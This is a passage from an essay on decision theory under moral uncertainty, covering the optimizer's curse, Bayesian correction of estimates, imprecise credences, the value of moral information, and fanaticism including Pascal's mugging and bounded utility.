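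Some estimates have already been partly corrected. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence that deworming raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake, because it would penalize the estimate twice for the possibility that luck inflated the experiment's result.

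### Thin and heavy tails

With a normal prior and normal errors, the corrected value should lie the same fraction of the way from the prior mean to the estimate, however extreme the estimate is. This can give odd results. If the prior has a mean of 0 and both standard deviations are 1, an estimate of 10 is corrected to 5. For 5 to be right, the option would have to be five standard deviations better than average and the error would also have to be five standard deviations, each of which has a probability of less than one in a million. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) calls this "conflict" because the posterior ends up far from both the prior and the observation.

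Such an estimate gives reason to doubt that both distributions are normal. One of them may have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, and it then matters a great deal which one does.

Suppose that nine-tenths of all options are ordinary, with true values that have a standard deviation of 1, but one-tenth are exceptional, with a standard deviation of 10. All the estimates are careful, with errors of standard deviation 1. Alternatively, suppose that all the options are ordinary, but one-tenth of the estimates are botched and have errors of standard deviation 10. Strictly speaking, mixtures like these have thin tails, but they behave like heavy-tailed distributions over a wide range. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) recommends them as priors because they are easy to calculate with. If all the means are 0, the corrected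 values are:

| Estimate | All normal | Some options exceptional | Some estimates botched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.90 | 0.10 |

An estimate of 5 is rare when the option is ordinary and the estimate is careful, so in both mixtures Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.88 that something unusual has happened. If the unusual possibility is an exceptional option, she should keep 99% of the estimate in that case, and the corrected value is 0.12 × 2.5 + 0.88 × 4.95, or about 4.65. If the unusual possibility is a botched estimate, she should keep only 1% in that case, and the corrected value is 0.12 × 2.5 + 0.88 × 0.05, or about 0.35.

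In the last column, a higher estimate can mean a lower corrected value. An option estimated at 3 has a corrected value of 1.32, while one estimated at 5 has a corrected value of 0.35. In 2012, Denrell and Liu made the related point that top performers aren't the most impressive when extreme performance is a sign of unreliability. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* applies this to choosing between charitable causes when people can estimate the value of some much more accurately than others.

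*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about training AI systems on imperfect measures of success, proves a general result about choosing only among options whose estimated value exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the estimates are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of these options approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises, so the advantage over picking at random shrinks toward zero.

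There is good evidence that true values are heavy-tailed in at least one field. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, discuss experiments in which internet companies show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, most changes had small effects, and a few outliers produced a large share of the gains. The company should therefore discount modest estimates heavily and very large ones only a little. If a change has to improve performance by 0.01% to be worth its cost, the estimated improvement should be at least 2.39 times its standard error. If it has to improve performance by 0.05%, the estimate should be at least 3.61 times its standard error. The required improvement is five times as large, but the threshold for the estimate is only about half again as high. It would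 be five times as high under a normal prior centered on zero.

Researchers disagree about which shape of distribution to use for charities. Karnofsky used normal and lognormal distributions (a quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed). Ord replied that a lognormal distribution is a useful approximation for health programs in poor countries but fails at both ends. Some programs do net harm, which a lognormal distribution rules out. Others save almost as much money as they cost, so there is no limit to how much good they can do per dollar. Karnofsky thought most of his arguments didn't depend on the distribution's shape.

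When values may differ by factors of ten or a hundred, as moral weights may, it is natural to apply the formula for normal distributions to their logarithms. Suppose a typical option is worth 1, and both the prior and the error have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. An estimate of 1,000 then shrinks halfway on the logarithmic scale, to 10^1.5, or about 32. This is the posterior median. MEC requires the posterior mean, which is about 119 because the distribution has a long upper tail. A reader of Karnofsky's post noticed that the mathematical write-up behind it had confused the median with the mean.

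### When nobody ever sees the true value

A company that runs online experiments can estimate everything it needs for the correction. It can work out the size of the errors from the number of users in each experiment, and it can learn from thousands of past experiments how much the true effects vary. Charity evaluators, by contrast, see only estimates, as titotal notes, and the spread of those estimates mixes real differences with errors. But they can sometimes pay for a larger trial to find out how far off an early estimate was.

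Moral values don't allow even this check. If Sophie decides that a chicken's suffering counts a tenth as much as a similar amount of human suffering, no later event will show her that the right figure was a thousandth. She will never be disappointed in the way Smith and Winkler describe, but the curse can still affect her choices. Suppose she compares charities that help ten different species, and she knows exactly how much suffering each prevents per dollar. The charity she ranks highest will probably help a species whose moral weight she has overestimated.

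She can't work out the size of her errors from her estimates alone. Suppose her estimates have a variance of 2, which is the sum of the variance of the true values and the variance of the errors. She should keep 95% of each estimate's distance from the prior mean if the true values account for 1.9 of that variance, but only 5% if the errors do. More estimates would not solve the problem. The two mixtures above produce exactly the same distribution of estimates: nine-tenths come from a normal distribution with variance 1 + 1 = 2, and one-tenth from one with variance 100 + 1 = 101. Yet an estimate of 10 should become 9.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

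She can estimate how much of the variance is random error by judging the same options again after she has forgotten her first estimates, then comparing the two sets. Suppose the random error has a variance of 0.5, out of a total of 2. She then knows that she should keep at most 75% of each estimate. But the right figure may be much lower, because the comparison can't detect errors that affect both sets equally, like the fixed error in the second compass. Comparing her estimates with those of people who share her biases has the same limitation.

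Karnofsky also mentions that he had not found a standard unit of "good accomplished" that was intuitive enough for him to express his uncertainty in. The problem is worse for someone who is unsure how to compare moral theories, since she may not know what a standard deviation of 1 would mean.

She may still be able to tell whether the correction could change her decision. Makins's lottery winner gave the malaria charity a score of 1,000 on the impartial view. With her other numbers fixed, the charity would still win under MEC as long as its corrected score stayed above 40. Suppose her prior mean for that score was 20. For the corrected score to fall to 40, w would have to be about 1/49, so the standard deviation of her error would be about seven times that of her prior. If she is sure that her judgment isn't that poor, she can choose the charity without knowing the exact discount. However,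 this assumes normal distributions. If there is a real chance that she made a serious mistake in the estimate, a score as high as 1,000 may itself be a sign that she did.

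## What if no prior can be defended?

The lottery winner didn't need an exact discount because Makins made her choice so lopsided. In closer cases, the answer can depend on a number that nobody can justify. Suppose a donor is unsure which of two moral theories is true and has three options, all valued on the same scale. Option A is worth 10 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2. Option B is worth 0 under theory 1 and 5 under theory 2. Option C is worth 3 under either. After much thought, she can rule out credences in theory 1 below 0.2 or above 0.5, but she has no reason to prefer any number in between. If p is her credence in theory 1, the expected choiceworthiness of A is 10p and that of B is 5(1 − p).

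| Option | p = 0.2 | p = 0.35 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B is best if p is below 1/3, and A is best if p is above 1/3. A traditional Bayesian would tell the donor to choose one value of p and use it.

### A hunch written as a number

Chris Smith led GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his roughly two and a half years there. In his 2019 essay *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse may be excellent for an organization with plenty of data on past results, but he thinks people choosing between charitable causes rarely have such data.

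Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with a method that looks simple but turns out to be more troublesome, typically because it requires something people don't have. Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean is simple if you have a good prior, but finding that prior may be as hard as the original decision.

A person can always make up a prior, but Smith doubts that this helps. He thinks probabilities become less useful as we move from coin tosses to next year's gasoline price, and then to questions such as whether an all-powerful god exists. An atheist might put the chance that one exists at 2%, but he probably couldn't explain why he chose 2% rather than 4% or 0.5%. Other atheists might say 10% or 0.001%. All these numbers are low, but the highest is 10,000 times the lowest, so they could lead to very different decisions.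 Smith calls them "hazy probabilities," and credences in moral theories seem at least as hazy.

One way to choose a prior without data is to treat every possibility as equally likely. This works if a friend calls from a coffee shop one block away and doesn't say which direction. It is riskier if a vitamin has large benefits at one dose and a charity wants to triple that dose. The charity may not know how the benefits change with the dose, but that is no reason to assume they are equally likely to grow faster or slower than the dose.

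Assigning equal probabilities can also lead to contradictions. Suppose someone knows only that an animal's welfare counts for at least a tenth as much as a human's and at most the same. If she spreads her credence evenly over that range, there is a 56% chance that the animal counts for at least half as much as a human. But she could describe the same range by saying that a human counts for between one and ten animals. If she spreads her credence evenly over those numbers, the chance is 11%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Chandler uses a contradiction of this kind to argue that a single probability function can't represent suspending judgment.

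Karnofsky's solution was to use intuition as the prior without trying to write it down. Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can put it into a formula. If Karnofsky can't do that, his intuitions may not be priors. Smith agrees with much of Karnofsky's advice but considers it ordinary critical thinking, which the word "Bayesian" makes sound more rigorous than it is.

Smith's main example is deworming, where GiveWell's estimate depends on follow-ups to a single study. The children in that study had much heavier infections than is typical today, and the health data don't easily explain why their later incomes rose so much. Some programs work in places where nearly all infections are light cases of roundworm or whipworm, which cause few obvious symptoms. To value these programs, analysts apply a series of discounts and assumptions to the study's results, and Smith doubts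 that anyone can do this reliably. He suggests asking experts how valuable it is to treat light infections, and expects that someone who did so would fund a different health program.

The example shows that a particular estimate may be unreliable, but a Bayesian with a skeptical prior about light infections would probably also have funded a different program. Asking experts doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse, because the curse affects every method of choosing, as a commenter pointed out in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay.

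A different commenter showed that a bad prior can make a choice worse than random. In the example, someone wants to pick the coin most likely to land heads from a set of twenty. She knows that one particular coin lands heads 70% of the time. The other nineteen are fair, but she doesn't know this, and for each of them she treats every possible bias as equally likely. She tosses each coin twice. If one of the nineteen lands heads both times, Bayes' rule gives it a 75% chance of heads on the next toss, so she prefers it to the 70% coin. At least one of the nineteen does this more than 99% of the time, so she picks the 70% coin only 0.4% of the time, compared with 5% if she chose at random. Smith and Winkler's correction removes the expected disappointment only if the prior is right.

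The defender of Bayesian methods in that discussion replied that all reasoning starts from assumptions that might be wrong, and that it is as hard to attack a particular prior as to defend one. He is right that giving up probabilities wouldn't remove the assumptions. But if two priors are equally hard to attack and lead to different choices, the donor still doesn't know which to use.

### Does acting reveal a credence?

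Smith quotes a common reply from Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argued that people must turn any kind of uncertainty into a credence to act. Smith answers that people don't have to turn ignorance into a probability distribution, and that he can decide what to do without probabilistic decision theory.

The donor's choice shows that Smith is right about this. If she picks A, she acts as if p were at least 1/3, and if she picks B, she acts as if it were at most 1/3, so her choice reveals a limit on p but not its exact value. If she picks C, her choice doesn't reveal even a limit, because C is never the best option. Even at p = 1/3, where the better of A and B is worth least, each of them is worth 3⅓.

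A Bayesian can object that this is what is wrong with C. If the donor can divide her money and the benefits are proportional to what she spends, putting a third into A and two-thirds into B gives her 10/3 if theory 1 is true and 2/3 × 5 = 10/3 if theory 2 is true. That is better than C on both theories. So she can act without a credence, but she may do worse than she could have.

She can also choose between A and B without preferring one or thinking them equally good. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. If she were indifferent, adding 0.1 to the value of B on both theories would make her prefer B, but if she is undecided because she can't defend any particular p, she may remain undecided.

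### How much evidence is behind the number?

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from what he called the weight of the evidence. New evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but it always increases the weight. For example, someone who has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses should have a credence of about 0.5 that it will land heads next time. She might also have a credence of 0.5 for a coin she has never seen tossed, but she would have almost no evidence for it. Similarly, two people might both have a credence of 0.35 in theory 1, one after years of study and the other a minute after hearing of it.

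Bayesians can represent this difference by how easily a credence changes. If someone starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, seeing a toss land heads raises her credence that the next one will too from 0.5 to 0.505 for the familiar coin, but from 0.5 to 0.67 for the new one. This is useful if she can gather more evidence before she decides. But if she has to bet now, the same bet has the same expected value on either coin, and the weight of her evidence makes no difference.

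Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow." No single set of credences fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. These people may be making a mistake, or they may reasonably prefer known odds.

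In 1982 Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a rule that takes the weight of evidence into account. In Elga's description (*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, 2010), a person considers a set of probability distributions and rates how reliable each one is. She discards those that aren't reliable enough, then picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility across the rest. If the donor keeps every p from 0.2 to 0.5, the minimums are 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 3 for C, so she picks C. If better evidence lets her discard everything outside 0.32 to 0.38, the minimums are 3.2, 3.1 and 3, so she picks A, even though her best single guess may have been 0.35 both times.

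However, a person can have plenty of evidence and still be unable to narrow the range. This can happen when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, and much of moral philosophy may be similar. The donor's range could be wide because she has read very little, or because she has read many good arguments on both sides.

### Credences as ranges

An imprecise credence is a belief state represented by a set of probabilities instead of one number. Philosophers often compare the set to a committee whose members each have a precise credence. Every member updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose the donor hears an argument that she thinks is three times as likely to seem convincing if theory 1 is true as if it is false. The member who began at 0.2 moves to 0.43, and the one who began at 0.5 moves to 0.75. A is now the best option for every member, so the donor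 can choose it without defending any particular prior.

James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise credences, argues that they are the proper response to unspecific evidence. Elga, who argues against this view, illustrates it with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody seems to have grounds for a credence of 54% rather than 18% that the next object will be toothpaste, and being better at calculating wouldn't help.

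This may suit ethics even better, since the evidence there is so unspecific. In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) allows that imprecise probabilities may model moral belief more plausibly than precise ones. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use precise credences but say their arguments would work equally well with imprecise ones. That may be true of their case for taking moral uncertainty seriously, but the donor can't apply MEC to a range of credences without a further rule.

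A very wide range also makes it impossible to learn. If the donor's range were 0 to 1, it would still be 0 to 1 after any ordinary evidence, because some priors in the range would start so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence would barely move them. Philosophers call this belief inertia. One solution is to exclude the extreme priors, but the donor would then need a reason to draw the line at 0.2 rather than 0.1. Vallinder argues that the problem is much more general than people had realized, and hard to avoid without giving up the idea that credences should be no more precise than the evidence.

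Joyce also holds that accuracy is what makes credences rational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016) that he can't combine this view with imprecise credences, because no suitable rule exists for scoring the accuracy of a set of probabilities.

### Four rules for choosing

Several rules extend expected value to a range of credences, and they disagree about what the donor should do.

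| Rule | What the donor may choose |
|---|---|
| Use the midpoint of the range | A |
| Pick the highest worst-case expectation | C |
| Pick any option that is best for some p in the range | A or B |
| Rule out only options that a single rival beats at every p | A, B or C |

The midpoint of her range is 0.35, where A is worth 3.5 and B is worth 3.25. Elga objects that this rule defeats the purpose of using ranges. If the evidence is too unspecific to support an exact credence, it is strange for the same evidence to support acting on one. The midpoint also depends on how she expresses the range. As odds, the range runs from 1:4 to 1:1, and she could reasonably treat 1:2 as the middle, since it is twice the first and half the second. But odds of 1:2 mean a credence of 1/3, at which A and B are tied.

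The worst-case rule selects C because its expected value is certain to be 3, while A's could be as low as 2 and B's as low as 2.5. But C is the only option that no credence would support, so the third rule excludes it. The last rule allows C because neither A nor B is always better. A is worse than C when p is below 0.3, and B is worse than C when p is above 0.4.

### Elga's argument for precise credences

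Elga argues that no rule of this kind is acceptable. His example uses two bets, but a similar one applies to the donor. Suppose she will decide whether to fund one project and, immediately afterward, whether to fund another. She knows both offers in advance and will learn nothing in between.

| Project | If theory 1 is true | If theory 2 is true | Expected value over her range |
|---|---|---|---|
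| First | −12 | +8 | −2 to 4 |
| Second | +14 | −6 | −2 to 4 |
| Both | +2 | +2 | 2 |

Funding neither project is worth 0. Since each project is better than nothing for some p in her range and worse for others, the two permissive rules let her refuse the first and then refuse the second. But funding both would have gained 2 on either theory. Someone with a precise credence would never refuse both, because she would refuse the first only if p were at least 0.4, and in that case she would accept the second.

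Elga considers several ways to prevent this result. One is to say that refusing the first project narrows her range, so that she would accept the second. But by the same rule, someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident that it was going to rain. Others would require her to stick to a plan or to avoid bad sequences of choices. Elga objects that once she has refused the first project, refusing the second has the same consequences as if nobody had offered her the first. If she cares only about those consequences, the earlier offer shouldn't affect what she may do now.

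He later accepted that the argument does not work against one rule. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he credits Sahlin and Paul Weirich with showing that the worst-case rule gives the right answer if the person can predict her own choices. If the donor accepts the first project, she will also accept the second, because doing so raises her worst-case expectation from −2 to 2. If she refuses the first, she will refuse the second too and end up with 0. Because she can foresee this, she accepts the first.

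Bradley and Steele defend imprecise credences more generally in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) and argue that people who have them can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In a 2026 forum discussion of Elga's paper, a commenter suggested comparing all the combinations at the start. The donor would then see that funding both projects is better than funding neither. She could end up funding neither only if she refused the first in order to fund the second, then refused the second too. This seems like a mistake in carrying out a plan, though Elga would ask what makes it a mistake if her range permits each refusal.

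His argument shows that permissive rules can have a drawback, but it doesn't give the donor any evidence for a particular p. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. She could adopt 0.35 to make her choices consistent, but 0.25 would make them just as consistent and would favor B.

### The value of moral information

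The donor could also try to find out more before she chooses. At p = 0.35, the best she can do now is A, which is worth 3.5. If she could first learn which theory was true, she would choose A if it was theory 1 and B if it was theory 2. Her expectation would be

0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 5 = 6.75

Learning the truth would therefore be worth 3.25 to her. The figure is 2 if p is 0.2, 3⅓ if p is 1/3, and 2.5 if p is 0.5, and it is never below 2 in her range. So although she can't decide between A and B, she can be sure that it is worth giving up as much as 2 to learn the truth first.

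Real inquiry is less reliable. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a foundation leader with $10 million to give away. Every $100 can either buy malaria nets that provide a year of healthy human life or fund campaigns against cages that spare 3,800 hens a year in a cage. She is 99% sure that sparing the hens has no value and gives 1% credence to the view that each hen spared is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. In expectation, spending the full $10 million on nets is worth 100,000 healthy years, and spending it on the campaigns is worth 38,000. Before choosing, she could investigate which view the philosophical arguments support.

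| How often the arguments favor the right view | Most she should pay to find out |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | Nothing |

At 70% reliability, learning that the arguments favor the hens would raise her credence only from 1% to 2.3%. The campaigns are the better choice only if her credence is above about 2.6%, so the investigation couldn't change her decision.

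These results depend on numbers as vague as those that Smith criticizes. If her initial credence were 0.1% instead of 1%, even certainty would be worth only $370,000. Her estimate of how reliable philosophical argument is may also be little more than a guess. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people look at how often moral inquiry has changed their minds and how much difference that made, but acknowledge that some of those changes may have come from overconfidence in a new argument.

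Imprecise credences can also make information seem harmful. Elga notes in his errata that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant evidence. A puzzle by Roger White, adapted to the donor's case, shows how. A friend who knows which theory is true writes its name on the heads side of a fair coin and the other theory's name on the tails side, covers the original markings, and tosses the coin. The donor can take a sure 4 or a bet that pays 10 if the coin landed heads.

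Before she looks at the coin, her credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 5 and she takes it. If she looks and sees "theory 1," the coin landed heads only if theory 1 is true. Her credence in heads now ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, so the bet's worst-case expectation is 2 and she takes the sure 4 instead. If she sees "theory 2," her credence ranges from 0.5 to 0.8 and she still takes the bet. The worst-case expectation of looking is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, so under this rule she should accept a loss of up to 0.5 to avoid looking. This seems a serious objection to using the rule in ethics, where people need all the evidence they can get.

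### When the ranking changes within the range

Many choices don't require an exact credence. If the donor had a fourth option worth 2 on both theories, she could reject it because C is better at every p. The defender of Bayesian methods in the forum discussion gives a similar example about moral weights. His best guess might be that one human counts for 90 chickens, but if he is confident that the figure is at least 60, he can use 60. If a charity that helps people still ranks above one that helps chickens, he doesn't need to defend the estimate of 90.

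When the ranking does change, as it does between A and B, the donor can conclude only that A is better if theory 1 is more than one-third likely. She can't conclude that A is the best option under MEC, although it comes out best at the midpoint, or that A and B are equally good. But she may find it easier to judge whether theory 1 is more than one-third likely than to choose an exact credence, and she can look for arguments that would settle the first question.

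The threshold also depends on the values, which she may know no better than p. If A were worth only 8 when theory 1 is true, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to about 0.38. If A were worth more than 20, it would be the best option throughout her range for p, and she would not need to narrow that range. If she is unsure of the exchange rate between the theories, investigating A's value may be more useful than investigating p.

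If she has to choose before she can learn more, the range allows either A or B. Dividing the money so that she gets 3⅓ under either theory is also reasonable if she wants to limit what she could lose, though at every p except 1/3 she could do better in expectation by putting it all into A or all into B.

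## Should a small credence in a theory with enormous stakes decide?

The donor could stop worrying about her exact credence if option A were worth enough. A less welcome result of the same arithmetic is that, under MEC, a moral theory with high enough stakes can determine what a person should do even when she is almost sure the theory is false.

Suppose a foundation director can fund either a clinic or research into insect suffering. She has a credence of 0.999 in an ordinary theory and 0.001 in a theory on which insects matter a great deal.

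| Option | Ordinary theory (credence 0.999) | High-stakes theory (credence 0.001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 100 | 0 | 99.9 |
| Research | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Under MEC, she should fund the research, by a margin of ten to one. She should still fund it if her credence in the high-stakes theory were only a little above 1 in 10,000. If the research were worth a billion on that theory, a credence of a little over 1 in 10 million would be enough.

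This particular result may be acceptable. People buy insurance against losses with a probability of less than 1 in 1,000, and few think them irrational. The more serious worry is that expected-value reasoning implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper or lower limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines fanaticism as the thesis that for any sure good, however large, and any probability, however small, some finite prize is big enough to make a gamble on it better than the sure good, with a matching claim about harms.

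MEC may be especially exposed to the problem. On the universal scale that MacAskill and colleagues defend, every theory has amplified versions that rank all options the same way but make everything matter twice as much, or a billion times as much. If the director's credence halves each time the stakes double, the expected stakes are 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 and so on. Each version adds 1, so the total is infinite. If her credence fell by two-thirds each time, the total would be finite. Baker (2024) points out in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that a theory and its amplified versions also explain their verdicts in the same way, so she has little except raw intuition for judging how fast her credence should fall.

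### Infinite stakes

The director can stop a theory with large but finite stakes from deciding her choice by finding strong enough evidence against it. If the stakes are infinite, she would have to be certain that the theory was false. Some absolutists hold that certain acts, such as murder, are wrong whatever the consequences, and a natural way to represent this is to give those acts a choiceworthiness of minus infinity. Baker agrees with MacAskill and colleagues that giving absolutism no credence at all would be overconfident, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended it. But any positive credence multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity, so even a one-in-a-trillion credence in absolutism would outweigh every finite consideration.

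If an act might be infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another, its expected choiceworthiness includes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Many people should probably give some tiny credence to theories of both kinds about almost any act, in which case MEC doesn't rank any of their options.

One repair is to subtract each option's chance of an infinitely bad result from its chance of an infinitely good one, and choose the option with the highest difference. Baker objects that someone following this rule would give up a guaranteed paradise of finite value for near-certain, enormous suffering if that raised the difference by a minuscule amount. Another repair uses surreal numbers, in which an infinite quantity ω minus itself is 0 and half of ω is less than ω. This makes the sums well defined, but a trillionth of ω is still larger than any finite number, so even a tiny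 credence in a theory with infinite stakes still determines the choice.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the practical danger with an imagined distant civilization that is very confident, correctly, that nobody can achieve anything of infinite value. It can spend its resources on a finite utopia or on looking for infinite value. If its members care more about any chance of infinite value than about finite goods, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure will make them more confident that the search is hopeless, but they may never be certain, so they will keep going.

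### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example of fanaticism uses only finite numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him. In the passage that *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes, Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the stranger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ = 100, and he finds no mistake in the calculation.

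In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour describes a mugger who doesn't need to claim magical powers. The mugger wants a free pint in a pub, and he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions will affect it.

Karnofsky answers in his post for GiveWell that Pascal fails to correct for noise in his estimate. By Karnofsky's formula, a claim of size X with an equally large error is worth only X/(X² + 1), so the mugger weakens his case by promising more. Karnofsky finds this intuitive because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred.

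Whether a small credence in a theory with enormous stakes should decide depends on how quickly the error in the estimate grows with the value claimed. Karnofsky's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With that prior, if the claimed value is X and its error has standard deviation s, the corrected value is X/(1 + s²).

| Claim (X) | Error equal to X | Error equal to √X | Error fixed at 100 |
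|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | almost 1 | 100 |

If the error grows only as fast as the square root of the claim, the corrected value levels off at 1. If the error is fixed, a large enough claim always outweighs the alternatives. Karnofsky's assumption is reasonable for a mugger who could have named any number, but less obviously right for an argument whose weak points stay the same as the stakes rise. For example, an argument about whether insects are conscious doesn't become less reliable when someone discovers that there are ten times as many insects as previously thought.

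The answer also needs a prior with thin tails. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, the probability that an action is worth 1,000,000 or more is smaller than 1 divided by a number with 200 billion digits. Nobody's experience can justify that much confidence. If Pascal gives a one-in-a-million chance to a different prior, on which the mugger has a one-in-a-million chance of being honest, the offer is worth at least X/10¹², ignoring any chance that it backfires, and this value grows without limit as X grows. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* raises a similar doubt that everyday decisions can show so much about sorcerers from other dimensions, and a concern that this way of reasoning would make people too skeptical of rare, extreme events.

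A prior small enough to make someone reject every mugger's offer can also make it impossible for her to learn from evidence. *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a shabby stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, for $5. If her prior for this is below 1 in a googolplex, she must keep disbelieving him even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette of him appears in the sky. The essay considers a milder penalty, based on a suggestion by Robin Hanson, under which the prior falls in proportion to the number of lives. The penalty then cancels out the number of lives, and only the strength of the evidence matters.

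Neither solution seems to carry over to moral theories. Pascal has met many people who broke their promises and none who could do magic, but the director has no comparable record of moral theories that turned out to have lower stakes than their defenders thought.

### A ceiling on value

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism would be to limit how much can be at stake on any theory. Baker replies that the person doing the calculation isn't free to impose such a limit. Under total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before, so total value has no upper limit. She may find a theory that limits value more plausible, but if she gives any credence to one that doesn't, large enough stakes can still dominate the result.

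She could instead leave the theories as they are and be cautious about how she combines them. Baker considers a rule that converts each choiceworthiness score x into a utility before averaging:

U(x) = 100 · tanh(x / 100)

This is close to x when x is small, but it levels off and stays between −100 and 100. For the director, the clinic now has an expected utility of 0.999 × 76.2 = 76.1. The research has 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and even an infinite score would count for only 100, so she should fund the clinic.

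The drawback is extreme caution near the ceiling. Suppose each life saved has a choiceworthiness of 1. Saving 300 people for certain has a utility of 99.5, while a 99% chance of saving everyone on Earth has a utility of 99, so she should save the 300. Near the floor, she should take equally extreme risks. She should prefer a 99% chance of any number of deaths and a 1% chance of none to 300 certain deaths. A higher ceiling would prevent these particular results, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers, and smaller probabilities could again decide what she should do.

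A ceiling can also nearly erase large differences in stakes between theories. In one of Baker's cases, a person has 0.49 credence in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 0.51 credence in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. Expected choiceworthiness favors the first option by 49,000 to 5,100, which seems right. After the conversion, both gaps are about 100, so it favors the second option, because the theory supporting that option is slightly more probable. My Favorite Theory gives the same result.

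If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, what she should do may depend on events that have nothing to do with her. Beckstead and Thomas note that if enough wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world would already be near its maximum value, and ending extreme poverty would add only trivial value. The ceiling can also favor long shots, even though it was introduced to stop them from dominating. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true may then be worth more than one that helps everyone if the official history is true, because the world has room for improvement only if its past was terrible.

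Baker's other objection is that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure how cautious to be. If the director gives equal credence to plain MEC and to the rule with a ceiling, and averages their scores, the research gets about 500 and the clinic gets 88. Baker doesn't claim that she should average them, since there is no accepted theory of how to handle this kind of doubt. But a defender of the ceiling has to explain why the director may ignore plain MEC when so much more is at stake if it is correct. The defender could say that people should follow the correct decision theory whatever they believe about it. This position accepts externalism about decision theory but rejects it about morality, and Baker leaves open whether it is defensible.

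### Discounting or ignoring small probabilities

Lara Buchak's theory of risk adjusts probabilities instead of values. In a simple example, a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so a coin toss for 10 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her rather than 5. If the director did this, the research would score 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1, and the clinic would score about 99.8. But if the research were worth a billion on the high-stakes theory, it would score 1,000 and beat the clinic. As long as the high-stakes theory gets any positive weight, large enough stakes will have the same effect.

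She could avoid that by giving sufficiently small probabilities no weight at all. This is an old idea. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended it recently. It has several costs:

- The result depends on how finely she describes the possibilities. A 50% chance of ten more happy years consists of countless slightly different futures, each of which may fall below the threshold. Moral theories have the same problem. Tracy was 98% confident in prioritarianism, but under a threshold of 2% she would have to ignore all 98 versions of it.
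- Small risks add up. Someone who ignores 10,000 independent risks of 1 in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of suffering at least one of the disasters.
- She may treat a terrible gamble as a good one. If a lottery almost always pays a penny but has a tiny chance of causing doom, she will value it as if it were simply a penny.

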